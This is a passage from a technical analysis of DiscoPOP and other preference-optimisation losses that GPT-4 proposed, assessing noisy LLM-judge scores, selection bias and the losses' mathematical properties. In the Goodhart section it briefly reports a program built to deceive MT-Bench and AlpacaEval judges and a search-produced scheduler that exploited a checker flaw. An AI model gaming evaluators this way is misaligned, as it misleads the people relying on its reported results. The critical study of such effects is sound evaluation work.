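The researchers added τ after the search so that β would keep its role from DPO and enter the formula only through the product βρ. They explain that otherwise changing β would change the shape of the loss, and training might not converge. The value of τ, 0.05, is therefore the β used in the search. Nobody tuned it, and the search could not compare it with other values. The researchers made a similar correction to four other discovered losses.

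The two versions agree at β = 0.05 and differ everywhere else. In GPT-4's version, the slope at ρ = 0 is

(1 − ln 2)/4 − 3β/4

This is positive only for β below about 0.10, so a larger β removes the rise at the start. But GPT-4's version has a worse problem once β exceeds 1. As ρ becomes more negative, the weight σ(ρ) shrinks more slowly than the exponential part grows, so the loss becomes extremely large for large errors. For β = 2.5 and ρ = −2, GPT-4's code gives a loss of 22.1, and the corrected formula gives 5.0.

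The correction removed a danger, but it also gave the curve a peak at every value of β. In the corrected formula, changing β only stretches or squeezes the curve along the ρ axis, so the low point is at ρ = −0.119/β and the peak is at ρ = 0.072/β.

### The film-review experiment

Lu and colleagues tested several values of β by training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write positive film reviews. The model could already write IMDb-style reviews. It received the first two to eight tokens of a review and continued it with up to 60 more. Each preference pair contained a more positive continuation and a less positive one, and training made three passes over the data. The experiment used the corrected forms of all the discovered losses.

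The reward is the score that a separate sentiment classifier, rather than a language model judge, gave each review. The researchers also measured the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. A good loss achieves a high reward with a small divergence, because a policy can otherwise raise its score by writing text very unlike normal reviews.

The table sets some of the results beside the positions of the low point and the peak.

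| β | Low point (ρ) | Peak (ρ) | Result with DiscoPOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −11.9 | 7.2 | Stuck on mostly negative reviews, reward about 0.15 |
| 0.025 | −4.7 | 2.9 | Better reward and divergence than DPO |
| 0.05 | −2.4 | 1.4 | Better reward and divergence than DPO |
| 0.1 | −1.2 | 0.72 | Better reward and divergence than DPO |
| 0.5 | −0.24 | 0.14 | Lower reward and larger divergence than at small β |
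| 1 | −0.12 | 0.07 | Lower reward and larger divergence than at small β |
| 2.5 | −0.05 | 0.03 | Collapsed |

At β = 0.01, the peak is probably too far away for training to reach. To reach ρ = 7.2, the policy must favour the chosen review over the rejected one about 1,300 times as strongly as the reference model does, and until then the loss pushes the policy towards the rejected review. At the minimum on the left, the policy favours the rejected review about 140,000 times as strongly as the reference does. The rejected reviews are the less positive ones, so a policy that settles there should write negative reviews, and this one did. Lu and colleagues also suspect that training got stuck in this minimum.

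At β = 2.5 and β = 5, the loss spiked, then dropped to zero, and the model produced invalid numbers. The researchers suspect a large gradient in the non-convex part of the loss. The slope with respect to ρ is β · f′(βρ), which at ρ = 0 grows from 0.04 at β = 0.05 to 1.96 at β = 2.5. At β = 2.5, the slope also reverses sign, reaching −1.87 at ρ = 0.1, so an ordinary training step can jump across the peak and back.

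Lu and colleagues propose fixing this with gradient clipping, which caps the size of each gradient. But the formula has another weakness that could produce invalid numbers. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, e^(−x) becomes infinite when x falls below about −88.7. By then the computer has rounded the weight σ(x/τ) to zero, and zero times infinity is undefined. This happens at ρ ≈ −35 when β = 2.5, which is conceivable during a spike, but would take ρ ≈ −1,770 when β = 0.05. Clipping might prevent the spike but would not remove the overflow. The paper's description fits both explanations.

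Between these extremes, DiscoPOP performed slightly better. At β = 0.05 and 0.1, it earned somewhat more reward than DPO, SLiC and two other discovered losses, PADLL and AQFL. At 0.5 and 1, it generally earned more than DPO. The divergence grew at these larger values, although a larger β should reduce it. DPO showed the same trend, so DiscoPOP's shape can't be the cause.

These leads are small, since the rewards that Lu and colleagues plot for the converged runs all lie between 0.86 and 0.98. Each reward is an average over ten rounds of generated text, which reduces the randomness from generating the reviews but not the randomness between training runs. The failure at β = 0.01 is far too large for either kind of randomness to explain. The researchers attribute the failures to the search, which used only β = 0.05. The position of the peak gives a more specific reason for the failure at the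 small β.

### Does the dip catch wrong labels?

Lu and colleagues also suggest why the shape might be useful. Preference data contain mistakes, and pairs with wrong or uncertain labels might fall in the dip, so that training stops trying to fit them. To check this, they compared the classifier's scores for the two answers in each pair of the film-review data after training.

Only 1.35% of the pairs lay between the low point and the peak. The classifier's score is the log-probability of "positive" minus that of "negative", and the scores within these pairs differed by 0.98 on average, compared with 3.90 for all other pairs. The researchers conclude that these pairs are harder to tell apart and that this supports their hypothesis.

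The paper's other numbers weaken this conclusion. It splits the remaining pairs into the 6.22% left of the low point and the 92.43% right of the peak, with average differences of 4.09 and 1.14. These averages cannot both be in the right place, because weighting them by each group's share gives 1.33, not the reported 3.90. Swapping them gives 3.90, so the corrected averages are 1.14 left of the low point and 4.09 right of the peak.

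| Position after training | Share of pairs | Average score difference |
|---|---|---|
| Left of the low point | 6.22% | 1.14 |
| Between low point and peak | 1.35% | 0.98 |
| Right of the peak | 92.43% | 4.09 |

The two answers in a pair left of the low point are almost as similar as those in a pair inside the interval. A low ρ therefore goes with similar answers in these data, but there is little evidence that the interval itself is special. DPO would probably produce much the same pattern, because answers that barely differ are the hardest to separate in training. Finding out whether DiscoPOP treats these pairs differently would require a comparison with a model trained by DPO.

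Similar answers also don't imply wrong labels. By the classifier's scores, a label is wrong if the rejected review scores higher than the chosen one, but the paper reports absolute differences, which don't show which review scored higher. The count of 1.35% is also uncertain. The interval is right if the researchers measured the pairs in ρ at β = 0.05. If they measured them in βρ, as the paper's labels state, the interval is twenty times too wide, and even fewer pairs lie on the rising stretch.

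The hypothesis is partly plausible. DPO keeps applying a strong gradient to a pair for as long as the policy gets it wrong. Under DiscoPOP, a pair left of the peak drifts towards the low point, where the gradient vanishes. This could keep the policy from fitting bad labels, and it would affect all the pairs left of the peak (7.6% of the data), not just the 1.35% on the rising stretch. But the low point also attracts correctly labelled pairs. At the start of training it attracts every pair, and it would hold a difficult but correctly labelled pair as firmly as a mislabelled one.

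Robust DPO is a loss designed for this purpose. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, it assumes that each label is flipped with a known probability ε and corrects the DPO loss accordingly:

( (1 − ε) · L(y_w, y_l) − ε · L(y_l, y_w) ) / (1 − 2ε)

Here L is the DPO loss, and the second term is the same loss with the two answers swapped. If the assumption holds, the errors cancel on average and the result equals the DPO loss on clean labels. With ε = 0.1, the slope is −0.625 at x = 0 and negative everywhere else, so this loss corrects for label errors without a dip. Unlike DiscoPOP, it requires an estimate of ε. A test on data with deliberately flipped labels could compare the two losses directly, and would show whether the flipped pairs collect at DiscoPOP's low point.

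### Use outside the original paper

DiscoPOP is easy to try because TRL, Hugging Face's open library for training language models, includes it. The library's *DPO Trainer* page lists it as "discopop", one of 15 loss types. The default is DPO's logistic loss. Users can set τ separately, combine DiscoPOP with other losses in a weighted sum, or compare the trained model with the reference model using a divergence measure other than the usual KL.

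TRL's defaults are τ = 0.05 and β = 0.1, so a user who changes only the loss type trains with a peak at ρ = 0.72, half its value in the search. The film-review runs at this β went well, so the default is probably harmless. Users who choose β = 0.01 to let the model move further from the reference model would shift the peak to 7.2, where the film-review training failed. Raising τ above 0.11 would remove the peak at any β, but it would also create a different loss that Lu and colleagues did not test. TRL also clips gradients by default, which is the remedy they propose for large β.

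Hugging Face overstates the evidence for DiscoPOP in its documentation. It describes τ = 0.05 as the value the paper recommends, although Lu and colleagues compared no other values. It also lists summarisation among the tasks on which DiscoPOP outperformed other losses, but DiscoPOP's reported scores on that task were slightly below the best.

Not all other libraries include DiscoPOP. The DPO code of Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, is based on TRL's and offers the logistic, hinge and IPO losses, plus "dpop", a loss with a penalty term that is unrelated to DiscoPOP. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) also uses the name DPOP for its own method. It compares that method with DPO and two newer losses, SimPO and AlphaDPO, on models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, but not with DiscoPOP.

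DiscoPOP appears not to have been independently tested in 2025 or 2026. TRL includes it, so people can use it, but that doesn't show how many do or what results they get. The evidence for its performance still comes almost entirely from the team that discovered it.

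## Do the judge's scores show that the discovered losses are better?

The team's first piece of evidence is the MT-Bench grades it used as fitness scores during the search. Each score is GPT-4's average grade for 160 answers, two for each of the 80 questions.

DPO's fitness is 7.888, DiscoPOP's is 7.916, and that of DBAQL, the highest-scoring loss in the search, is 7.978. DiscoPOP's lead over DPO is 0.028, or about 4.5 points in total across 160 answers, and DBAQL's is 0.090, or about 14.5 points. Even one missing grade matters at this scale. The squared logistic loss's fitness in the printed run, 7.60062893, is an exact average over 159 grades, so GPT-4 probably failed to return a readable grade for one answer. If that answer deserved a 3, leaving it out raised the average by 0.029, about as much as DiscoPOP's lead over DPO.

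### How noisy is the fitness?

Lu and colleagues report one fitness score per loss, so their results don't show how much scores would vary between identical training runs. But they do report scores for three models that should be almost equally good. Their own DPO model scored 7.888. Hugging Face's official model, a second baseline trained with the same DPO recipe, scored 7.810. The model trained with the first loss proposed in the printed run, DPO with a negligible margin, scored 7.709.

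The three scores have a mean of 7.802 and a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the mean) of 0.089. DiscoPOP leads DPO by about a third of a standard deviation, and DBAQL leads DPO by about one.

Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the scores are normally distributed, a 95% interval for the true value runs from about 0.05 to 0.56. The models also aren't exact repeats, because Hugging Face trained its model separately, and small differences in the set-up may explain part of the gap.

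Another near-repeat in the printed run suggests that 0.089 may be too low. PADLL scored 7.941, and the same loss with a margin of 0.2 scored 7.613. The margin shifts the input to the logistic function by 0.01 and halves the weight of pairs with ρ between 0 and 0.2. All pairs start in that interval, but most should soon leave it, and the optimiser largely cancels a change that scales all gradients equally, so a real effect of 0.33 is hard to believe. PADLL's score was also the highest of 14, so it was probably lucky, and a repeat would be expected to score lower.

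Other researchers have had similar trouble with MT-Bench. *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor* (2025) reports that the same model often received different scores on the same question. *SimPO* (2024), which introduced a preference loss that needs no reference model, found that MT-Bench separated the competing methods poorly. The paper suggests that small differences may be random because the benchmark has few questions and grades each answer on its own.

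MT-Bench scores can still reveal a bad loss. In the printed run, the model trained with the label-smoothing loss scored 6.425, about 15 standard deviations below the three DPO-like models. The search could therefore discard failures reliably but could barely rank the good losses.

### Picking the best of a hundred

A search adds a bias of its own, because it reports the highest of many noisy scores. Suppose that 100 losses are all exactly as good as DPO and differ only by luck. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. With the estimates above, the expected best score is

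7.80 + 2.51 × 0.089 ≈ 8.03

This is higher than DBAQL's 7.978, so the search did worse than 100 copies of DPO would have done, probably because most proposals really were worse than DPO. If 30 of the 100 were exactly as good as DPO and none were better, the factor would be 2.04 and the expected best score would be 7.98, almost exactly what the search found.

The argument does not depend much on the estimate of 0.089. If DPO's true level is its score of 7.888, the assumption least favourable to its rivals, then noise of 0.090 / 2.04, or 0.044, is enough for the best of 30 equal losses to lead by 0.090. That is slightly below the bottom of the 95% interval. The MT-Bench scores therefore give no good reason to think that any discovered loss is better than DPO. They don't show that the losses are equal either, because the noise could hide a small real improvement.

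Oved and colleagues point to the same bias in language-model searches generally. The best score among k candidates rises with k even if the candidates do not improve, which decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. The usual protection is to retest the winners on something the search did not use.

### The held-out results

Lu and colleagues ran such tests. AlpacaEval 2.0 consists of about 800 single-turn instructions. For each one, a version of GPT-4 compares the trained model's answer with a reference model's answer and picks the better one. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the trained model wins. Because judges tend to prefer longer answers, the benchmark also gives a length-controlled win rate, which uses a statistical model to remove the effect of length.

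The second test was summarisation. The researchers trained Gemma with each loss on about 8,000 preference pairs from TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries of 694 posts with summaries that human raters had preferred.

The table gives the win rates in percent, with standard errors. The AlpacaEval columns use GPT-4's answers as the reference.

| Loss | Fitness | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | TL;DR |
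|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7.888 | 11.23 ± 0.97 | 12.81 ± 0.66 | 88.27 ± 1.07 |
| DPO (Hugging Face's model) | 7.810 | 11.99 ± 1.00 | 14.73 ± 0.71 | – |
| SLiC | 7.881 | 10.67 ± 0.94 | 13.16 ± 0.69 | 83.02 ± 1.29 |
| KTO | 7.603 | 12.57 ± 1.00 | 13.58 ± 0.67 | 85.34 ± 1.18 |
| DBAQL | 7.978 | 10.68 ± 0.92 | 11.41 ± 0.57 | 84.71 ± 1.21 |
| AQL | 7.953 | 11.11 ± 0.96 | 13.63 ± 0.68 | 81.87 ± 1.32 |
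| PADLL | 7.941 | 14.07 ± 1.04 | 14.89 ± 0.66 | 88.54 ± 1.05 |
| AQFL | 7.931 | 13.63 ± 1.05 | 15.55 ± 0.71 | 85.03 ± 1.22 |
| CELL | 7.925 | 10.27 ± 0.93 | 12.26 ± 0.61 | 86.33 ± 1.14 |
| DiscoPOP | 7.916 | 13.21 ± 1.02 | 14.78 ± 0.67 | 87.63 ± 1.10 |
| PFL | 7.900 | 8.15 ± 0.83 | 10.67 ± 0.57 | 79.84 ± 1.35 |

On AlpacaEval, DiscoPOP beats DPO by 1.98 points. Treating the two errors as independent, the standard error of this difference is about 1.41, so the lead is 1.4 standard errors. PADLL's lead of 2.84 points is 2.0 standard errors, which would just pass the usual 5% test if PADLL were the only loss being compared, but the comparison included seven losses. Because all models answered the same instructions, comparing them instruction by instruction might be more precise.

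These errors account for the limited number of instructions but not for random variation between training runs, which Hugging Face's DPO model suggests is large. Its length-controlled win rate is 14.73, nearly the same as DiscoPOP's 14.78. DiscoPOP's two-point lead on this measure is only over the DPO model that Lu and colleagues trained themselves.

The same problem affects the result they single out as significant. When the judge compared each model with Gemma as it was before preference training, DiscoPOP had the highest length-controlled win rate, 65.18 ± 0.32. The team's DPO model had 63.34 ± 0.30 and Hugging Face's had 59.88 ± 0.41. DiscoPOP leads the team's DPO model by only 1.84 points, while the two DPO models differ by 3.46 points, nearly seven standard errors.

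As a group, the seven discovered losses did no better than DPO. Their average AlpacaEval win rate is 11.59, compared with 11.61 for the two DPO models. With length control, the averages are 13.31 and 13.77. Three of the seven beat both DPO models on the plain win rate, and four fell below both. Some of the differences among the seven are probably real, since PADLL's lead over PFL is more than four standard errors.

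On TL;DR, DPO is level with DiscoPOP or ahead of it. Measured against the human-preferred summaries, DPO's win rate is 0.64 points higher, well within the error, and its length-controlled win rate is 0.94 points higher. Measured against summaries from the model before preference training, DPO has the higher plain win rate (54.38 to 53.46), but DiscoPOP has the higher length-controlled win rate (55.10 to 54.64).

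### Did fitness predict the held-out results?

DBAQL had the highest fitness, but it scored lower than DPO on both held-out tasks. KTO had by far the lowest fitness in the table but beat DPO on AlpacaEval.

A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the losses in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Across the seven discovered losses, fitness has a rank correlation of 0.32 with the AlpacaEval win rate, 0.14 with the length-controlled rate, and 0.00 with the TL;DR win rate. The 0.32 depends on PFL, which came last on both fitness and the AlpacaEval win rate. Without PFL, the correlation is −0.09.

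Seven losses are too few to tell a correlation of 0.3 from zero. These seven were also the top of about 100, and their fitness scores lie within 0.08 of each other, which is less than one standard deviation of the noise. A weak correlation is therefore expected, even if fitness separates good losses from bad ones over its full range. But it means the order of the top seven gave almost no information about which of them to use.

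The researchers didn't use that order. Choosing DiscoPOP by its held-out results was sensible, but it turned the held-out tests into a second round of selection. If seven losses are equally good and each score has a standard error of one point, the loss with the highest score will appear, on average, 1.35 points better than it is. The bias for DiscoPOP is probably smaller, because it came third on AlpacaEval and second among the seven on TL;DR. To remove the bias altogether, the researchers would have had to test DiscoPOP again after choosing it.

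Still, there is some evidence that DiscoPOP transfers to other tasks. The search used only MT-Bench grades and a single training dataset, yet DiscoPOP then worked on single-turn instructions, summaries and GPT-2's film reviews. A sentiment classifier scored the reviews, so a loss that only produced text GPT-4 rates highly would have had no advantage there. PFL shows that such transfer is not guaranteed. The results support the claim that a language model wrote a new loss that performs about as well as DPO on several tasks at its usual settings, but not the stronger claim that DiscoPOP is better than DPO.

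### Biased judges and Goodhart effects

More training runs would average out the noise but would not remove a bias in the judge. If GPT-4 tends to rate longer answers higher, a loss that makes a model wordier will score higher in every run. On TL;DR, controlling for length lowers PADLL's win rate against the human-preferred summaries from 88.54 to 76.13, but lowers DPO's only from 88.27 to 82.82. PADLL therefore matches DPO at summarising only if length is not corrected for.

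GPT-4 both proposed the losses and judged the models trained with them, but it had little opportunity to favour itself. During the search, it graded only Gemma's answers. On AlpacaEval, it compared the models' answers with GPT-4's, but a preference for its own style would lower every model's win rate and hardly change their order. A loss could still gain an unfair advantage by making Gemma write more like GPT-4. Agreement among MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and TL;DR would not rule this out, because GPT-4 judged all three.

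Judges can also be badly wrong. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, built a program that gave every question the same irrelevant answer, which they had designed to deceive the judge. The program scored 9.55 on MT-Bench and had a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. A search over preference losses can't directly write such text, because a loss only changes how strongly the model learns from existing answers. Small gains from length or style are a more realistic worry.

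Searching harder makes a biased measure worse. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise it. Oved and colleagues found a clear example in a task where programs had to schedule 100 transactions. The official checker never tested whether a schedule included all of them. In two of 40 runs, one of the search systems produced a program that scheduled only one transaction and scored more than four times as high as any earlier result. The flaw was there from the start, but it took many runs to find a program that exploited it fully, and repeating the measurement would only have confirmed that program's score.

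DBAQL could be a mild case of the same Goodhart effect, or its high score could be luck. A few more training runs would help to tell which. If its fitness fell back to about 7.8, the high score was luck. If its fitness stayed near 7.98 while its AlpacaEval win rate remained low, the loss would raise MT-Bench scores in a way that does not carry over to AlpacaEval. The noise is large enough to explain the result, so we don't need to assume a Goodhart effect.

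### Do preference losses differ once someone tunes them?

All candidates in the search used the same learning rate and the same β. Mahadik (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, varied both settings over a dense grid and found that DPO's results depend strongly on them. Settings that minimised the loss on held-out data were only weakly related to those that gave the best benchmark results. A new loss can therefore beat DPO at one setting merely because DPO works better at another. The choice of settings can also favour DPO, and it probably did here, because Lu and colleagues took theirs from a recipe that had produced a strong DPO model.

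In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tuned eight preference losses separately, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on TL;DR, seven of the losses had win rates between 90.2% and 92.6%, including DPO at 91.2%. The eighth, ASFT, had 87.2%. With 500 test posts, the standard error of each rate is about 1.3 percentage points.

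The losses differed more on general instructions with an 8-billion-parameter model. The four pairwise losses, which depend only on the difference between the two answers' scores, won 19.0% to 21.5% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, another benchmark with a GPT judge. The four pointwise losses, which push the chosen answer up and the rejected answer down separately, won 13.5% to 17.3%. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that this distinction matters most and that most other differences disappear after tuning. All seven discovered losses depend on differences between the two answers, so they are variations within the pairwise group, where the tuned losses performed similarly.

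In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) compared 20 preference methods, including DPO, on school mathematics problems with exact answers, which can be scored without a judge. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model five times with each method. Models trained with DPO solved 49.8% of the problems on average, and those trained with ORPO, the best method, solved 53.9%. After correction for the 19 comparisons with DPO, no method was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points.

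Li concludes that changing the loss brings negligible gains, but his experiment could not have detected a small gain. The scores from DPO's five runs had a standard deviation of 2.27 points. If another method's scores varied as much, it would need to beat DPO by about six points to meet his strict threshold for significance. He also used each method's published default settings instead of tuning them. A software fault adds to the uncertainty. Twelve of the 20 methods each ended all five runs with the same training loss, although different random seeds should have produced different losses.

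His results also show that a ranking can carry over poorly to another model size or benchmark. SimPO was the worst of five methods at 1.5 billion parameters and the best of five at 7 billion, where it solved 85.8% of the problems and DPO solved 83.9%. At 1.5 billion parameters, the scores of five training methods spanned 19.3 points on the type of problem used in training, but only 0.54 points on a harder mathematics test. A search that scores every candidate with one model and one benchmark may find a loss that is best only for that model and benchmark.

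Neither comparison included DiscoPOP, but they make it less likely that its shape alone gives it a large advantage, because many human-designed losses were also claimed to be better and those claims did not hold up under equal conditions. *SimPO*, for example, reported a lead of 3.6 to 4.8 points over the best competing method on AlpacaEval. After tuning by Gorbatovski and colleagues, SimPO's lead over DPO on Arena-Hard was 2.5 points, with overlapping confidence intervals.

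### What better evidence would cost

Repeated training runs are the most direct remedy, and the number of runs depends on the size of the lead. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% level. If the standard deviation is σ and the true lead is d, each loss needs about

n = 2 · (2.8 · σ / d)²

training runs. With σ = 0.089, confirming DBAQL's lead of 0.090 would take about 15 runs each for DBAQL and DPO, or 120 GPU-hours. Confirming DiscoPOP's lead of 0.028 would take more than 150 runs each and about 1,200 GPU-hours, three times the training cost of the whole search. A lead that small would hardly be worth confirming.

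A search could run each loss once, discard the obvious failures, and then repeat only DPO and the best seven losses, training each five times. These 40 runs would take 160 GPU-hours and reduce the standard error of each average fitness to about 0.04. The same amount of compute would also be enough to train DPO with 40 different combinations of β and learning rate. This would be a fairer baseline because it would show whether the search over formulas found anything that ordinary tuning would have missed.

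Adding a second judge takes even less work because it can grade existing answers. It should come from a different developer than the first, and comparing the two judges' scores would reveal preferences peculiar to GPT-4. The comparison would not reveal biases that both judges share, such as a bias toward long answers, so length control remains useful.

Tasks with exact answers don't need a judge, and small models make it affordable to repeat experiments. Li's study, with about 240 training runs, took roughly 235 GPU-hours and cost about $705. But a mathematics score is weak evidence of whether people like an assistant's answers, and someone would have to check the winner again on a larger model because SimPO's rank changed. The program that checks the answers also needs care, as the transaction scheduler example shows.

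The remaining safeguard is a test that nobody looks at until the search has ended and the researchers have chosen a single winning loss. DiscoPOP's formula has been fixed since 2024, so anyone could run such a test now. The two DPO models' length-controlled AlpacaEval rates suggest a standard deviation of about 1.4 points between training runs, although two models are too few for a reliable estimate. If that figure is right, eight runs each of DPO and DiscoPOP should be enough to detect a true lead of two points on a new but similar benchmark. The runs would take about 64 GPU-hours in total.

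## Do the discovered preference losses belong to known families?

The scores provide little evidence that the discovered losses are better than DPO, but the losses' formulas mostly show whether they differ from earlier ones.

### Generalized preference optimization

In February 2024, four months before DiscoPOP appeared, Tang and colleagues described the f(βρ) family of preference losses. They treat preference learning as a binary classification task of predicting which of two answers the rater chose. The prediction is the sign of x = βρ, and a negative x counts as an error.

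Counting errors gives no gradient, so classifiers train on a smooth function f(x) instead. Statisticians have studied such functions for decades, and Tang and colleagues allow any that is convex and has a negative slope at zero as a preference loss. DPO, SLiC and IPO all meet these conditions. The paper also lists three classification losses that had no counterpart in preference training: the exponential loss e^(−x) from the 1995 AdaBoost algorithm, the truncated square max(0, 1 − x)², and the 2008 Savage loss 1/(1 + e^x)².

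To see what the conditions achieve, suppose that a share p of raters would prefer answer A to answer B, and let x now measure how far the policy has moved towards A. The average loss over many raters is

R(x) = p · f(x) + (1 − p) · f(−x)

The slope of R at zero is (2p − 1) · f′(0). If most raters prefer A, then 2p − 1 is positive, so a negative f′(0) makes R fall as x rises from zero. R is convex whenever f is, and a convex curve that falls at zero has its minimum to the right of zero. The x that minimizes R therefore has the sign that matches the majority's preference. A loss with this property is called classification-calibrated. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that calibrated losses also improve the policy.

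Convexity is sufficient for calibration but not necessary. The Savage loss is not convex, although Tang and colleagues list it among the convex losses. It levels off at 1 for very negative x, and to the left of x = −0.69 it bends the wrong way. It is calibrated all the same, because

R(x) − R(−x) = (2p − 1) · (f(x) − f(−x))

If f is strictly decreasing, f(x) is smaller than f(−x) for every positive x. When a majority prefers A, every positive x therefore gives a lower average loss than −x. So any strictly decreasing f with a negative slope at zero is calibrated, even if it isn't convex.

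Tang and colleagues also extend DPO's equivalence with reward modelling to every loss of the form f(βρ), provided the reward model is fitted using the same f. Their proof only substitutes one quantity for another, so this result doesn't require f to be convex either, and it also covers DiscoPOP.

Within the family, the choice of f made little difference in practice. Tang and colleagues trained summarisation models with all six losses at many values of β and graded them with an 11-billion-parameter preference model. The losses reached similar peak performance at similar distances from the reference model, but at different values of β. The squared and truncated squared losses did best at a β of about 1, and most of the others at about 10. The exponential loss may have done slightly better than the rest, but they caution that the difference might not be statistically significant.

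### Where the seven losses fall

The table classifies the losses in Lu and colleagues' catalogue as GPT-4 coded them, with β set to 0.05, the value used in the search.

| Loss | Construction | Function of ρ alone? | Convex? | Slope at ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CELL | Half logistic, half exponential | Yes | Yes | Negative |
| DiscoPOP | Logistic and exponential, mixed by σ(ρ) | Yes | No | Positive |
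| AQL | Logistic and hinge, mixed by roughly σ(βρ) | Almost | No | Negative |
| PADLL | Logistic, with half the weight if ρ is negative | Yes | No, it jumps at zero | Negative |
| AQFL | Logistic and hinge, mixed by the distance of ρ from a batch value | No | – | Negative |
| DBAQL | Logistic and exponential, mixed by the variance of ρ in the batch | No | – | Negative |
| PFL | Logistic or hinge, depending on which answer the policy finds more probable | No | – | Negative |

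Only CELL belongs to the family as Tang and colleagues define it. CELL is a fixed average of two functions that were already on the family's published list. Both functions are convex and have a negative slope at zero, so their average also has these properties.

CELL is also an example of a new formula that can act like a change of β. Tang and colleagues show that near ρ = 0 every smooth member of the family behaves like IPO with β multiplied by |f″(0)/f′(0)|. This factor is 0.5 for DPO and 0.83 for CELL. At the start of training, CELL with β = 0.05 therefore holds the policy to the reference model about as firmly as DPO with β = 0.083.

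A mixture of two convex losses can be non-convex when the mixing weight varies with ρ, as in DiscoPOP and AQL. AQL's weight also depends on a batch average, but GPT-4 scaled this average down so much that it changes the sigmoid's input by at most 0.00025, so AQL is in practice a fixed function of ρ. The function is concave around zero but decreases everywhere, which makes it calibrated by the mirror argument.

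AQL and the fifth proposal in the printed run both mix logistic and hinge loss. The fifth proposal weights them by σ(ρ) instead of σ(βρ), so its weight changes twenty times as fast. The hinge and exponential losses have the same value and slope at zero, so the fifth proposal has exactly DiscoPOP's upward slope at the start. It scored 7.669, compared with 7.953 for AQL and 7.916 for DiscoPOP. With one noisy run each, these scores don't settle whether the upward slope matters, but they give no sign that it helps by itself.

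PADLL multiplies the DPO loss by 0.9 for pairs with ρ ≥ 0 and by 0.45 for the rest, so the loss jumps from 0.31 to 0.62 as ρ reaches zero from below. The jump doesn't affect gradient descent, because the gradient of a step function is zero wherever it exists. Training uses only the slopes on either side, which are always negative, so PADLL acts as DPO with half the gradient on misranked pairs.

### The losses that use more than ρ

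DBAQL, the top scorer in the search, is close to DPO. Its logistic part uses β/0.9, its exponential part uses 0.9β, and the weight of the logistic part is σ(variance of ρ). The "quantile" in its name refers to a number that the code computes but never uses. Each processor handled two pairs at a time, so the variance probably comes from two values. If these differ by 3, the variance is 4.5 and the logistic part has 99% of the weight. Since ρ is summed over all the tokens of both answers, such differences should be common soon after training starts. From then on, DBAQL is nearly DPO with β = 0.05/0.9, or about 0.056.

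Before that point, training can also reduce the loss by pushing the values of ρ for different pairs apart. This happens because the gradient also passes through the variance, and a larger variance moves weight from the larger exponential part of the loss to the smaller logistic part. With two pairs per processor and ρ near zero, this effect outweighs the normal gradient while the two values of ρ differ by roughly 0.24 to 2.9, and it pushes the lower value down. DBAQL therefore trains some pairs in the wrong direction at first, as DiscoPOP does, and then becomes DPO.

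AQFL begins as an equal mixture of logistic and hinge loss. The logistic share grows slowly as ρ moves away from a value calculated from the batch, reaching 90% at a distance of 22. The pairwise KTO loss in GPT-4's first message already used batch averages.

PFL is the furthest from the family. It checks whether the policy gives the chosen answer a higher log-probability than the rejected one, ignoring the reference model. If so, it applies half the logistic loss, and otherwise twice the hinge loss. The log-probability of a whole answer falls as the answer gets longer, so the result of this check depends partly on which answer is shorter.

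GPT-4 also left β out of PFL's code, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. The hinge part then stops training on a pair once ρ reaches 1. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −42 and the rejected one −38. The policy ranks them correctly only when ρ exceeds 4, but PFL stops training on the pair at 1. This may be one reason PFL did so badly on the held-out tests.

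### Is DiscoPOP calibrated?

DiscoPOP meets neither of the family's conditions and doesn't decrease steadily, so neither argument for calibration applies. Its average loss, R(x), has to be calculated directly. With 60% agreement among raters, R(x) is 0.847 at x = 0. Its lowest value for x ≤ 0 is 0.808, near x = −0.25, and its overall minimum is 0.738, at x = 0.78, which is on the correct side of zero.

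The same is true at every other level of agreement above one half. For x greater than about 0.21, f(x) is smaller than f(−x), so the mirror argument applies. Closer to zero, the average loss stays above the minimum it reaches at positive x. DiscoPOP is therefore calibrated at τ = 0.05, despite its slope at the start.

The next table gives the x that minimises the average loss. PADLL's values are for the curve that its gradient follows, without the jump.

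| Loss | 51% agreement | 60% agreement | 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.04 | 0.41 | 2.20 |
| SLiC | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| IPO | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Exponential | 0.02 | 0.20 | 1.10 |
| PADLL | 0.73 | 1.10 | 2.89 |
| DiscoPOP | 0.51 | 0.78 | 2.29 |

When raters are almost evenly split, DPO and IPO hardly move the policy, while DiscoPOP and PADLL move it strongly toward one of the two responses, as the hinge loss does. This large shift is a weakness if the aim is to ignore doubtful labels. In a real dataset, most pairs appear only once, with one label, so a policy can approach these values only by generalising across similar pairs.

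Calibration also concerns only where the average loss is lowest, and training may stop elsewhere. At 60% agreement, DiscoPOP's average loss has a second, shallower minimum at x = −0.25, and a gradient descent step from zero moves towards it. PADLL's average loss also has a second minimum, at x = −0.29, although the loss itself falls everywhere except at the jump.

### Losses designed for wrong labels

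PADLL and DiscoPOP may both be connected to noisy data. GPT-4 designed PADLL to give misranked pairs less weight because they "could be outliers or errors", and Lu and colleagues suggested that DiscoPOP's dip might catch wrong labels. Several people had already designed losses for noisy data.

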